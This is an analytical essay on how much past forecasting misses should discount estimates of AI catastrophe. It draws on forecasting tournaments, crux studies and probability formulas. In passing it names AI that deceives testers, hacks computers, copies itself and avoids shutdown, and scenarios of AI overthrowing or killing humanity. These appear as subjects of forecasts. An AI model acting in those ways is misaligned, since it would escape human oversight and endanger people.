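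*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that this is too kind to Cotra. It accepts that rough guesses can work well together. If someone multiplies five numbers that are each off by a factor of about 2, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically off by a factor of less than 5. But each guess must have some connection to reality, and most of the computation in the evolutionary anchor took place in nematode worms, which surely have little to do with how hard it is to build an AI. Alexander replies in effect that the extreme anchors cancelled out, and that the most plausible one alone gives nearly the same date. The essay compares this to a growth forecast that includes both the Second Coming and an alien landing, which might cancel out, but nobody would trust the rest of the forecast.

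They also disagree about whether a new method has arrived. Since 2024, companies have improved their models by letting them spend more computation while answering. The author thinks this is exactly the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind, and that it explains much of the recent rapid progress. Alexander thinks it was too small to matter on a scale of twelve powers of ten. A commenter who partly defended Cotra estimated that it had provided about two years of progress almost for free, but said it soon becomes too expensive to extend further.

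The criticism that would count most against Cotra's other work is that she may have adjusted her inputs until the answer sounded respectable. One of Alexander's readers suspected that if she had used a better figure for algorithms, she would have changed some other number to keep the date reasonable. Alexander answered that she had only one good study to draw on, so she had little room to adjust that figure. The reader pointed out that when Cotra later moved her median to 2040, she changed several other parts of the model, so she had plenty of room elsewhere. Neither can prove their case, but if the reader is right, correcting the figure for algorithms wouldn't stop her from adjusting other inputs, and a report that reaches a comfortable conclusion deserves less trust however many trends it contains.

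On the evidence so far, the miss is a strong reason to distrust long-range dates that depend on a number nobody has studied carefully. It is a much weaker reason to distrust trends in computing power, which roughly matched Cotra's predictions. The miss also doesn't confirm her linking premise. With the right growth rates, her model matches today's forecasts, but those forecasts could all be wrong about how much computation is enough.

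### There is no trend in catastrophes

Seismologists can estimate how often huge earthquakes happen partly by counting small ones, because in their records earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. They have also seen enough huge earthquakes to check those estimates. Nobody has a record like this for AI catastrophes. People can count smaller incidents, such as AI systems deceiving testers or breaking into computers, but more incidents might only mean that more people are using AI and looking for trouble. Forecasting human extinction from these incidents requires a further premise linking the two, and nobody has been able to test such a premise because no AI disaster of that size has happened.

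A good record on AI capabilities therefore supports only part of a forecast of catastrophe. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AI capable of overthrowing humanity will exist by 2035, and a 20% chance that it would do so if it existed, which puts the risk at 10%. If she raises the 50% to 80% because of *AI 2027*'s record, the risk rises to 16%. Even if she became certain that such an AI was coming by 2035, the risk would rise only to 20%, unless its early arrival also left less time to make it safe. Test scores and revenue don't give her a reason to go higher, because they don't show how likely the AI would be to turn on people.

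One critic has complained that *AI 2027* is really two stories, one in which things go on much as before until early 2027 and another in which they then change enormously. All the grades so far are for the first story. FutureSearch wrote that the early matches made the later parts of the scenario more likely, which is reasonable for the parts about faster research and better hacking. But in one of the scenario's two endings the AI kills nearly everyone, and *AI 2027* bases that on an argument about what training does to an AI's goals, which no curve in the scenario measures.

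## Checking whether near-term accuracy carries over to long-run risk

A good record on near-term questions may still be evidence of a forecaster's skill. If that skill is general, people who did well on questions about 2025 should also do better than others on questions about 2100. Nobody can check this directly for many decades, but researchers can check whether accurate forecasters stay accurate for a few years and whether they tend to hold any particular view about long-run risk.

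### Forecasting skill lasts, on similar questions

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied a tournament on world politics in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. People who had been accurate before were reliably more accurate later, so their good records weren't just luck. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, used data from two seasons of a geopolitical tournament and found that intelligence, measured before the forecasting began, consistently predicted accuracy. They describe forecasting skill as a stable trait. It is therefore reasonable to trust someone less because of a bad record if the next questions resemble the old ones.

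Identifying good forecasters takes many questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe a method in which organisers ask a hundred or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, then pick the top 2% of forecasters. People with records like this are called *superforecasters*.

There is much less evidence about long-range forecasts. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, mention that in one large comparison of superforecasters with other people, the average question was open for 214 days. A question asked in 2022 about extinction by 2100 is open for about 130 times as long. They also cite a 2023 study in which Philip Tetlock, who pioneered research on superforecasters, and several colleagues looked at forecasts up to 25 years ahead. On at least some types of question, experts beat simple extrapolation from base rates, but they were much less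 accurate than over periods of up to two years. So some skill can survive for 25 years, though these were questions about slow changes in world politics, for which history provides base rates. (AI systems now tie with professional forecasters on questions that resolve within months, as Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), but nobody knows how good they are at long range either.)

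### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to connect short-run accuracy with long-run risk began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts better, brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the Institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts, has the two numbers the other way round, but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction.)

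Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. Then they joined teams, debated, revised their forecasts, and wrote a joint summary of the best arguments for high and low forecasts. The Institute offered rewards for accuracy and prizes for good written reasons. Waiting until as late as 2100 to pay participants was impractical, so for dates after 2030 it used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for also predicting the other participants' forecasts accurately.

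The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the tournament defined as leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median AI expert gave 3%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for experts. Four months of discussion changed few minds, although participants could earn money by persuading each other.

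Neither the experts nor the superforecasters are a neutral sample. People discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts also dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

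The fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores put the chance of extinction from AI at only 0.088%, and the corresponding fifth of AI experts, just five people, put it at 0.24%. These figures don't show that better forecasters worry less, because reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing what others think. Superforecasters scored better mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

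### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Institute published the results that September, and summarised them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
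|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters had expected the gold medal in 2035, and experts had expected it in 2030. The experts' probability of 8.6% was close to the 8% that Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky.

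Each of the four results favours the experts over the superforecasters, by a factor of 2.2 to 3.7. Multiplying the factors would give about 65 to 1, but all four results depend on how fast AI improves in general, so together they count as little more than one miss, with a factor of about 2.5.

Both groups made the opposite mistake on some climate technologies, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times. The superforecasters were closer on these questions, and their errors show that they don't underestimate every technology.

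The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants still failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence of beating the no-change rule but no evidence of beating the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. That is no reason to apply them to extinction, because a rule that always predicts no change gives extinction a probability of zero and would be right every time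 until extinction happened.

The Institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their beliefs about long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### What a correlation near zero can mean

People arguing about AI often claim that the best forecasters think the risk is low, or that they think it is high. The tournament supports neither claim, and it is a better test than the examples people cite because it scored everyone on the same questions. One person discussing the tournament noticed that several forecasters with strong results in Alexander's yearly contests gave higher risks than the average superforecaster, but admitted that the sample was tiny and left plenty of room for confirmation bias. Someone who prefers low numbers can cite the superforecasters instead.

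But the tournament could have missed a modest link between forecasting skill and beliefs about risk. Suppose that on a 100-question test, lasting skill explains 80% of the differences between people's scores and luck explains 20%. By the standard formula for shortening a test, skill would explain only about 60% on a test of 38 similar questions. The added luck weakens the measured correlation, so a real correlation of 0.2 between skill and beliefs about risk would show up as about 0.16. Among 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15, so the tournament would have missed a real correlation of 0.2 about half the time, though it would almost certainly have found one of 0.5.

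Many of the questions also had nothing to do with AI. Someone who knows a lot about the price of hydrogen could score well without understanding anything that matters for AI risk. Scores on the AI questions alone would be more relevant but much noisier, and the four AI questions in the table largely measure the same thing.

According to the tournament's original report, the most and least worried participants also made surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators, although they disagreed enormously about extinction. The results on those indicators therefore can't favour either side by much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will be able to embarrass them by showing they were wrong. That would explain why strong believers in AI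 risk made extreme forecasts only about the distant future. It may be part of the reason, but someone who thinks the danger comes from AI much more capable than today's should also make ordinary forecasts about 2024 and alarming ones about 2100. The same bias could also affect the superforecasters' low forecasts for 2100, which are just as hard to check.

Skill can also carry over even when near-term accuracy has almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk. Suppose the best possible estimate of the risk is 3%. Skilled forecasters all say 3%, while unskilled ones are far off, half of them too low and half too high. Skill then carries over perfectly, but the two groups' average estimates are about the same, so there is almost no correlation. A researcher could look for this kind of skill by checking whether accurate forecasters agree with each other more closely than inaccurate ones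 do. Closer agreement would still be weak evidence, because people can agree for bad reasons.

Very small probabilities are a separate problem. A forecaster can show with a few dozen questions that they can tell 30% from 70%, but showing that they can tell 0.38% from 3% takes far more. If a hundred independent events all failed to happen, the result would favour someone who had given each a 0.38% chance over someone who had said 3% by only about 14 to 1. People may also lack stable beliefs about probabilities this small. When the Institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. Experts and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed, but nobody has shown by how much.

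So the null result removes a reason for trusting one side more than the other. It can't show that near-term accuracy is worthless for judging long-run risk, because none of the long-run questions has an answer yet. The Institute plans to compare forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050, which will at least show how well forecasting skill lasts over a few decades.

### Twenty-two people look for a test

New forecasts might settle the matter if old ones can't. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues asked eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were very worried about AI to work together to find *cruxes*, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such catastrophes included extinction and a collapse from which humanity would not recover for a million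 years.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics' estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates did so for a reason unrelated to the sceptics: governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously.

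Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could state the other's arguments well. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said there was no evidence that the groups would have agreed even after 1,000 hours.

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones. Here are the median risk estimates for five of them, depending on the answer:

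| By 2030 | Sceptics, if yes | Sceptics, if no | Worried, if yes | Worried, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 0.10% | 25% | 22.8% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 28% | 16.7% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 0.10% | 0.10% | 6% | 32.4% |
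| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 0.20% | 0.12% | 40% | 18.9% |
| AI solves novel maths problems | 0.12% | 0.10% | 20% | 23.8% |

(Because these are medians of different people's answers, they don't average exactly to each group's starting estimate.)

Learning the answer to the METR question would bring the groups closer together than learning the answer to any other question. For a typical pair who began 22.7 percentage points apart, it should close the gap by about 1.2 points on average. Most of that comes from the worried person lowering their estimate if METR finds nothing. If METR does find something, that person's estimate would rise from 22.9% to 30.5%, and the two would be further apart than before.

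Some of this stubbornness follows from arithmetic. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't think there is more than a 10% chance that evidence will soon raise their estimate above 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates has to equal the present one. A sceptic should therefore expect their estimate to change very little, though a surprise could still change it a lot. The median sceptic thought METR had only a 1% chance of making such a finding, and would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold if it did.

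Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would pay attention to superforecasters, but the median sceptic wouldn't move at all if leading alignment researchers changed their minds. Both sides defer to experts but have already chosen different ones, and a good near-term record on the other side probably wouldn't persuade them to switch.

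The sceptics and the worried group agreed more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, kill half of humanity or make life miserable within the next thousand years. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

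### Should the misses on AI raise the sceptics' estimates?

Sceptics can reasonably answer that the misses should hardly matter. Those in the 2023 project already expected very capable AI this century and still put the risk near 0.1%. They argued that killing everyone is extremely hard, that people would respond to early signs of danger, and that nobody has good evidence that AI would want to harm large numbers of people. An AI winning an Olympiad medal doesn't bear on these arguments. The closest thing to a test is the maths crux in the table, because AI systems have since proved open conjectures. The sceptics had said that if AI solved novel maths problems, their estimate would be 0.12%, and the median worried participant would have become slightly less worried. So neither side thought in 2023 that this kind of progress was much evidence about catastrophe.

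But many superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did rely on slow AI progress. One of the two main points in the teams' arguments about AI risk was whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median of 0.225% for human extinction from AI by 2100, rising to 1% if *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can replace human labour, arrived by 2070. A superforecaster with those estimates who became certain, because of the misses, that AGI would arrive by 2070 should therefore more than quadruple their estimate. The AI experts went from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. If both groups agreed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the gap between them would widen from about 2 percentage points to 5.

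The sceptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly is more doubtful, because their views about both danger and progress rely on it. If they are wrong about how fast AI improves, they could also be wrong about how much time people will have to respond to early signs of danger. Some of the harm they expect in later centuries would then happen in this one. The size of this effect is hard to estimate, but if everything happened twice as fast as they expected, their estimate for 2100 might roughly double.

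The misses are also a reason to distrust very low estimates of AI risk from people who gave 2.3% to something that happened three years later. A little doubt can change a very low estimate a lot. If a superforecaster at 0.38% thinks there is a 10% chance that the experts' 3% is right, the superforecaster's estimate rises to 0.64%. If an expert gives the superforecasters' figure the same 10% chance, the expert's estimate falls only from 3% to 2.74%.

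The misses probably justify a two- to fivefold increase for a superforecaster whose low estimate depended on slow progress, and much less for one who already expected powerful AI. Neither increase would bring the estimate close to 20%. A larger increase would require evidence about dangerous behaviour or how well people control it, and the METR question comes closer to that than any exam score. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that METR or a similar group would report the relevant abilities by the end of 2030, and the median worried participant gave 25%. Such a report would favour the worried group by 25 to 1, while no report by then would favour the sceptics by only about 1.3 to 1.

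## Turning the record into a discount

Trust in a forecaster and the probability of what they forecast don't fall by the same amount. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that connects them. They begin by noting that when an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability has to allow for the chance that it isn't:

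P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | unsound) × P(unsound).

P(catastrophe | unsound) is the *fallback probability*, or how likely you would think catastrophe was if the argument turned out to be unsound. A bad track record lowers P(sound) but usually doesn't change the fallback probability.

Ord and colleagues were mostly concerned with reassuring arguments. Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is, the real figure is just over one in a million, a thousand times higher. One chance in a thousand may even be generous. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all checked as carefully as the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In 1999 physicists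 calculated that a new collider at Brookhaven had less than two chances in a billion per year of producing a particle that could destroy the Earth. The collider had been running for five years when two other researchers found a gap in the reasoning. (They fixed it, and the corrected risk was even lower.)

The same formula lowers very high probabilities. Suppose an argument makes extinction 99% likely if it is sound, and the fallback probability is 5%. To end up at 95%, someone must be about 96% confident that the argument is sound, which is a lot of confidence to have in an argument about machines that nobody has built.

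### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. An argument makes some AI catastrophe 90% likely if it is sound, and the reader's fallback is 5%. She can't judge the argument, so she judges the arguer. She thinks an argument like this is 60% likely to be sound if it comes from a reliable arguer and 20% likely if it comes from an unreliable one, and she gives even odds that this arguer is reliable. That makes the argument 40% likely to be sound, and the risk is

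0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 5% = 39%.

Then she learns that the arguer got an earlier forecast badly wrong, and that an unreliable arguer is three times as likely as a reliable one to make such an error. The odds that the arguer is reliable fall from 1:1 to 1:3, a probability of 25%. The argument is now 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30% likely to be sound, and the risk is about 31%.

Two more misses, independent of the first and of each other, bring the odds of reliability to 1:27 and the risk to about 23%. Even if she loses all trust in the arguer, the risk falls no lower than 22%, because unreliable people sometimes make sound arguments and she had some reason to worry before she heard this one. The first miss lowers the risk by more than 8 points, the next two together by about 7, and all further misses together by about 1. Critics therefore accomplish little by adding more old errors to the list once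 she has accounted for the first few.

If all three misses came from one shared premise, they count as about one, and she should stay near 31%. If she has checked the whole argument herself and judges it 40% likely to be sound, she should stay at 39% whatever the record, because the arguer's past misses then give her no further evidence about whether the argument is sound. If one of the misses shows that a premise of the argument is false, that is a fault in the argument, and her check should have caught it. A reader who has checked about half of the argument should probably end up around 35% after one miss.

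Hits should also change the risk estimate. Suppose reliable arguers miss 20% of the time and unreliable ones 60%, which gives the threefold ratio. Reliable arguers are then twice as likely to be right (80% against 40%), so a single hit would have raised the estimate from 39% to about 45%. One hit and one miss together would have lowered it to about 36%.

### Changing the inputs

| What changes | Start | One miss | Three independent misses | All trust lost |
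|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 31% | 23% | 22% |
| The fallback is 1% | 37% | 28% | 20% | 19% |
| The fallback is 30% | 54% | 48% | 43% | 42% |
| A miss is only 1.5 times likelier from an unreliable arguer | 39% | 36% | 30% | 22% |
| The reader starts out 90% sure that the arguer is reliable | 53% | 48% | 31% | 22% |
| An unreliable arguer's argument is only 2% likely to be sound, and the fallback is 1% | 29% | 16% | 5% | 3% |

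In most of these cases, even a complete loss of trust cuts the estimated risk by about half or less. In the last row, however, three misses cut it by more than 80%, and losing all trust cuts it by 90%. A discount that large is right when the arguer's word is nearly all the evidence, meaning that the argument would be almost worthless from an unreliable person and nothing else suggests any danger. Many people who dismiss AI risk because of somebody's bad forecasts seem to assume this is their situation. They may be right, but they can't establish that from the forecasts, because it depends on how good the rest of the evidence is.

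A reader could reach the 30% fallback in that row, even though few people would start there, because the fallback has to include every other argument for the same conclusion. If she knows a second, independent argument that also makes catastrophe 90% likely, and thinks it 30% likely to be sound, then her fallback for the first argument is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 5%, or about 30%. Discrediting the first argument would therefore lower her estimate much less than if she didn't know the second.

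Physicists have deliberately backed up one reassuring argument with others in case the first was wrong. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. In a 2008 safety analysis, physicists argued that such black holes would evaporate at once. In case that was wrong, they argued that black holes that didn't evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, and that charged ones produced by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. In case that was wrong too, they showed that neutral black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure, though they didn't think the analysis should be the last word. Sceptics about AI risk could copy it. An argument that AI will never be capable enough to take over, backed by a separate argument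 that a capable AI would be easy to control, is much stronger than either alone, provided the two don't rest on the same assumption.

It also helps to ask what kind of mistake the arguer tends to make. Ord and colleagues say a sound argument needs an adequate background theory, an adequate model built from that theory, and correct calculations. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because his theory lacked radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out a reaction in one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft to a calculation error when one piece of software used imperial units.

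Suppose the 40% in the example came from a 60% chance that the theory is adequate, a 70% chance that the model is, and a 95% chance that the arithmetic is right. If the arguer's past misses were arithmetic slips, the reader might cut the 95% to 85%, and the risk would fall only to 35%. If the misses came from applying good theories badly, she might cut the 70% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 22%. Slips are also the easiest errors for others to find and correct, so an old one is little reason to doubt a calculation that others have since repeated.

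### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a technology as radical as AI, just as people at the beginning of the printing press or fossil fuels had no real idea what was coming. He called extinction by AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", and concluded that we should go ahead with AI. Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), which defines the fallacy as reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine.

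It is easy to make the same mistake with a bad forecasting record. Someone who says "The experts keep getting AI wrong, so nobody knows anything, so there is no need to worry" starts with a fair reason to lower P(sound) but then sets the fallback to zero without giving a reason. In the worked example, a reader who doesn't trust the arguer at all should still be at 22%, and even a reader who is certain the argument is unsound should be at 5%.

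Alexander tried to find a better version of Cowen's argument, using the example of an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, and that wouldn't be comforting. One version of the argument would list a hundred possibilities (the aliens are missionaries, they want to buy uranium, they are long dead) and give killing everyone a 1% chance because it is only one of them. But the list could be made longer or shorter, and the items on it aren't equally likely. Another version would say that without proof the chance has to be zero. He wrote that doctors made this mistake early in 2020 when they said, before anyone had done a study, that there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people.

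Cowen could answer that he was recommending a policy, not estimating a probability. New technologies have mostly been good for us, and people who try to foresee their effects in detail mostly fail, so perhaps it is wiser to go ahead without trying. That position is more reasonable, but it still depends on the chance of extinction being low, because a policy that has worked well for inventions that couldn't kill everyone may not work well for one that could.

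Uncertainty doesn't make a catastrophe likely either. Using ignorance as a reason for a high probability is the same mistake as using it as a reason for a low one. Alexander says that a statement you know nothing about, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should get a probability of 50%. If we applied this to extinction, we would give 50% each to extinction in the 2030s, the 2040s and the 2050s, which adds up to 150% even though extinction can happen only once.

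### Setting the fallback

Ord and colleagues call the fallback the hardest part of their formula to estimate, and people's estimates of it for AI differ by a factor of a hundred or more. History is the most obvious place to look for evidence. Alexander imagines someone arguing that people have survived every one of the hundred or so big inventions made since farming began, which suggests a base rate of about 0%. He then gives the opposite argument, that about a dozen times a species in our ancestry has given rise to a more intelligent one and the older species has disappeared each time, which suggests a base rate of about 100%. People on the rationalist forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and advise against it.

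Neither comparison is very good. None of the hundred inventions was cleverer than its inventors, and some of the dozen species probably evolved into their successors rather than being wiped out by them. But a reader can combine the two. A standard rule for small samples adds one to the number of times the event happened and two to the number of chances it had, then divides the first by the second. That gives about 1% for the inventions and 93% for the species. A reader who thinks the inventions are the better comparison, and gives them 90% of the weight, gets a fallback of about 10%, most of which comes from the species. To get down to 2%, she would have to give the species only about 1% of the weight.

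Sceptics can reply that anyone can invent a frightening comparison, and that the starting probability should be much lower. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) makes this case in *Epistemics*. He argues that high levels of existential risk are an extraordinary claim, and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, not just a few suggestive considerations. His examples of people who ignored this rule include Hanson on UFOs and Yudkowsky on the Bank of Japan. The rule is plainly correct when expressed in odds. If a claim starts at one in 10,000, evidence that favours it by 1,000 to 1 raises it only to about 9%.

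It is hard to decide whether a claim is extraordinary. Thorstad's reason for calling a claim extraordinary is that most observers find it so. That is a good reason in the case of UFOs, because there is a long history of sightings that turned out to be nothing. AI has no such history, and many of the people who study the technology don't find the claim extraordinary. A low fallback is defensible, but it can't rest only on how strange the conclusion sounds.

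Other people's estimates of the whole risk are too high to use as the fallback. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave 3% for extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. These people had already heard the arguments and allowed for some chance that the arguments are sound, so their fallbacks must be lower than their estimates. Someone who uses 3% as the fallback and then adds the argument on top has counted part of the argument twice.

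The fallback needs some reason behind it, such as a mechanism or a comparison. Otherwise, because it is never exactly zero, we would have to be afraid of everything. Ord and colleagues consider whether their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. For AI there are several possible reasons, for instance that humans control the other animals largely because we are more intelligent.

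People can often make a decision even when they can't agree on the fallback. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the launch that destroyed it. They had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Risk managers usually have to use imprecise, disputed probabilities from experts' judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. A reader can therefore run the calculation with each fallback that seems reasonable and see whether her decision changes. In the table, after three misses, a fallback of 1% gives a risk of 20% and a fallback of 30% gives 43%. If a precaution is worth taking at any risk above 10%, it is worth taking with either fallback.

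Ord and colleagues also calculate how low the fallback would have to be for a risk to be acceptable. Suppose a critic thinks the argument for catastrophe is only 1% likely to be sound and claims that the total risk is under 1%. The argument alone contributes 0.9%, so the fallback has to be below about 0.1%. The more critics discredit the argument, the more their own estimate depends on the fallback, and attacking the arguer doesn't support that number.

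### Garfinkel, Ngo and Shah on overconfident thinkers

The discussion so far has treated the arguer as either reliable or unreliable, but many interesting thinkers are both original and overconfident, and it isn't obvious how to treat their arguments. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argued that nobody should defer more to Yudkowsky on the size of the risk than to any other intelligent person who has thought about it for a long time. He suggested giving a lot of weight to the average view of such people, but warned that those who choose to study AI risk may be the ones most inclined to think it large.

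In an argument about whether to fund an organisation to solve Yudkowsky's health problems, Ngo assumed that its value depended mainly on whether Yudkowsky's key claims were right. Yudkowsky put the probability of that at 90%, and Ngo put it at 10%. Ngo preferred to halve Yudkowsky's figure for overconfidence and then give it a weight of 30%, which raised his own estimate to about 20%. If he instead gave Yudkowsky no more weight than any other researcher, and all the others agreed with Ngo, the estimate would stay at about 10%. Ngo argued that this twofold difference hardly matters because the other uncertainties in a grant are much larger.

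The two methods can give even closer results for the headline risk. Suppose one of ten informed people gives 95% and the other nine average 5%. Weighting all ten equally gives 14%. Halving the 95% and giving it 30% of the weight, with the other 70% on the nine's average, gives about 18%. Either method is adequate for deciding how worried to be.

Rohin Shah thought Ngo's calculation was a crazy way to compare charities. By the same reasoning, two people who gave supporters of deworming children a 70% and a 50% chance of being right could differ about its value by only a factor of 1.4, when in fact such estimates can differ enormously. Shah gave several examples in which he and Yudkowsky differed by orders of magnitude. One was the calculation that near-certain doom from AI makes work on pandemics almost worthless. Shah also guessed that Yudkowsky would give a typical set of alignment papers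 less than a 1% chance of helping a newcomer become a good researcher, while Shah would give them more than 50%. Shah had heard, second-hand, that Yudkowsky thought he could reduce the risk by perhaps ten percentage points if he had more energy and better project management, and the rest of the field by only a hundredth of a point. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed so much.

Averaging across views removes most of these huge differences when one view makes something nearly worthless, but a view that makes something enormously valuable can dominate the average even with little weight. In the pandemic example, suppose a reader gives Yudkowsky's uncorrected 99.99% a weight of 30% and Ngo's 10% the remaining 70%. Work on pandemics keeps 63% of its value, because on Ngo's estimate there will probably be a future to protect, so Shah's factor of 10,000 nearly disappears. But suppose Yudkowsky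 thinks one project is a thousand times as valuable as another, and everyone else thinks they are equal. If his view gets a weight of 30%, the average makes the project about 300 times as valuable. With a weight of only 1%, it is still about 11 times as valuable.

*Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (Ngo, 2022) proposes working out a plan under each worldview and then combining the plans, for example by giving each a share of the budget, instead of averaging probabilities. One of his reasons is that averaging can give a more optimistic answer than any of the views being averaged. To add percentages to his example, suppose one friend thinks you have a 90% chance of getting into MIT and a 10% chance of being happy there, and another thinks the reverse. Both think you have a 9% chance of getting in and being happy. Averaging each number separately gives 50% and 50%, which multiply to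 25%.

Ngo also thinks overconfidence often makes little difference to advice. Someone who is 90% sure that a technology will arrive within ten years and someone who is 50% sure will probably both tell you to prepare for it. He would judge a record mainly by whether the forecasts were original and pointed in the right direction, and much less by calibration. He admits that advice is harder to score than predictions, and that some choices, such as going left or right, allow no compromise.

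Shah accepted that this was a reasonable way to defer but said the weights still matter. Cutting someone's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the money. So a bad record also matters under Ngo's method, though it changes a worldview's share of the money rather than anyone's beliefs.

Ngo's method suits a foundation with many grants to make, because it could let Yudkowsky direct 30% of them. It is less useful to a reader who wants to know whether AI is likely to kill her children, because she can't divide a belief that way. Garfinkel's approach is the better starting point for her. Garfinkel later conceded that his post had not properly weighed Yudkowsky's misses against Yudkowsky's long experience of the subject, and that its central claim was therefore "importantly under-supported". But he stood by the point that being early doesn't make someone accurate. The first person to take the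 covid lab-leak theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, and may have become attached to it or believed it before there was enough evidence. Another participant thought Yudkowsky had been the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk between about 2004 and 2014, but still advised moving towards his probabilities without adopting them. This is in effect a compromise between Garfinkel and Ngo, and it seems sensible.

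### Mistakes in applying the discount

A reader can easily count a miss twice. In the worked example, the reader began with even odds that the arguer was reliable. If she chose even odds because she had already heard about the famous miss, she shouldn't lower them again when a critic reminds her of it. Doing so would take her to about 31%, when the evidence supports 39%. The same mistake is possible with Ngo's method. If a reader halves Yudkowsky's 90% to correct for overconfidence and then, for the same reason, cuts his weight from 30% to 10%, the result is 13.5%, barely above the 10% she would have had without him.

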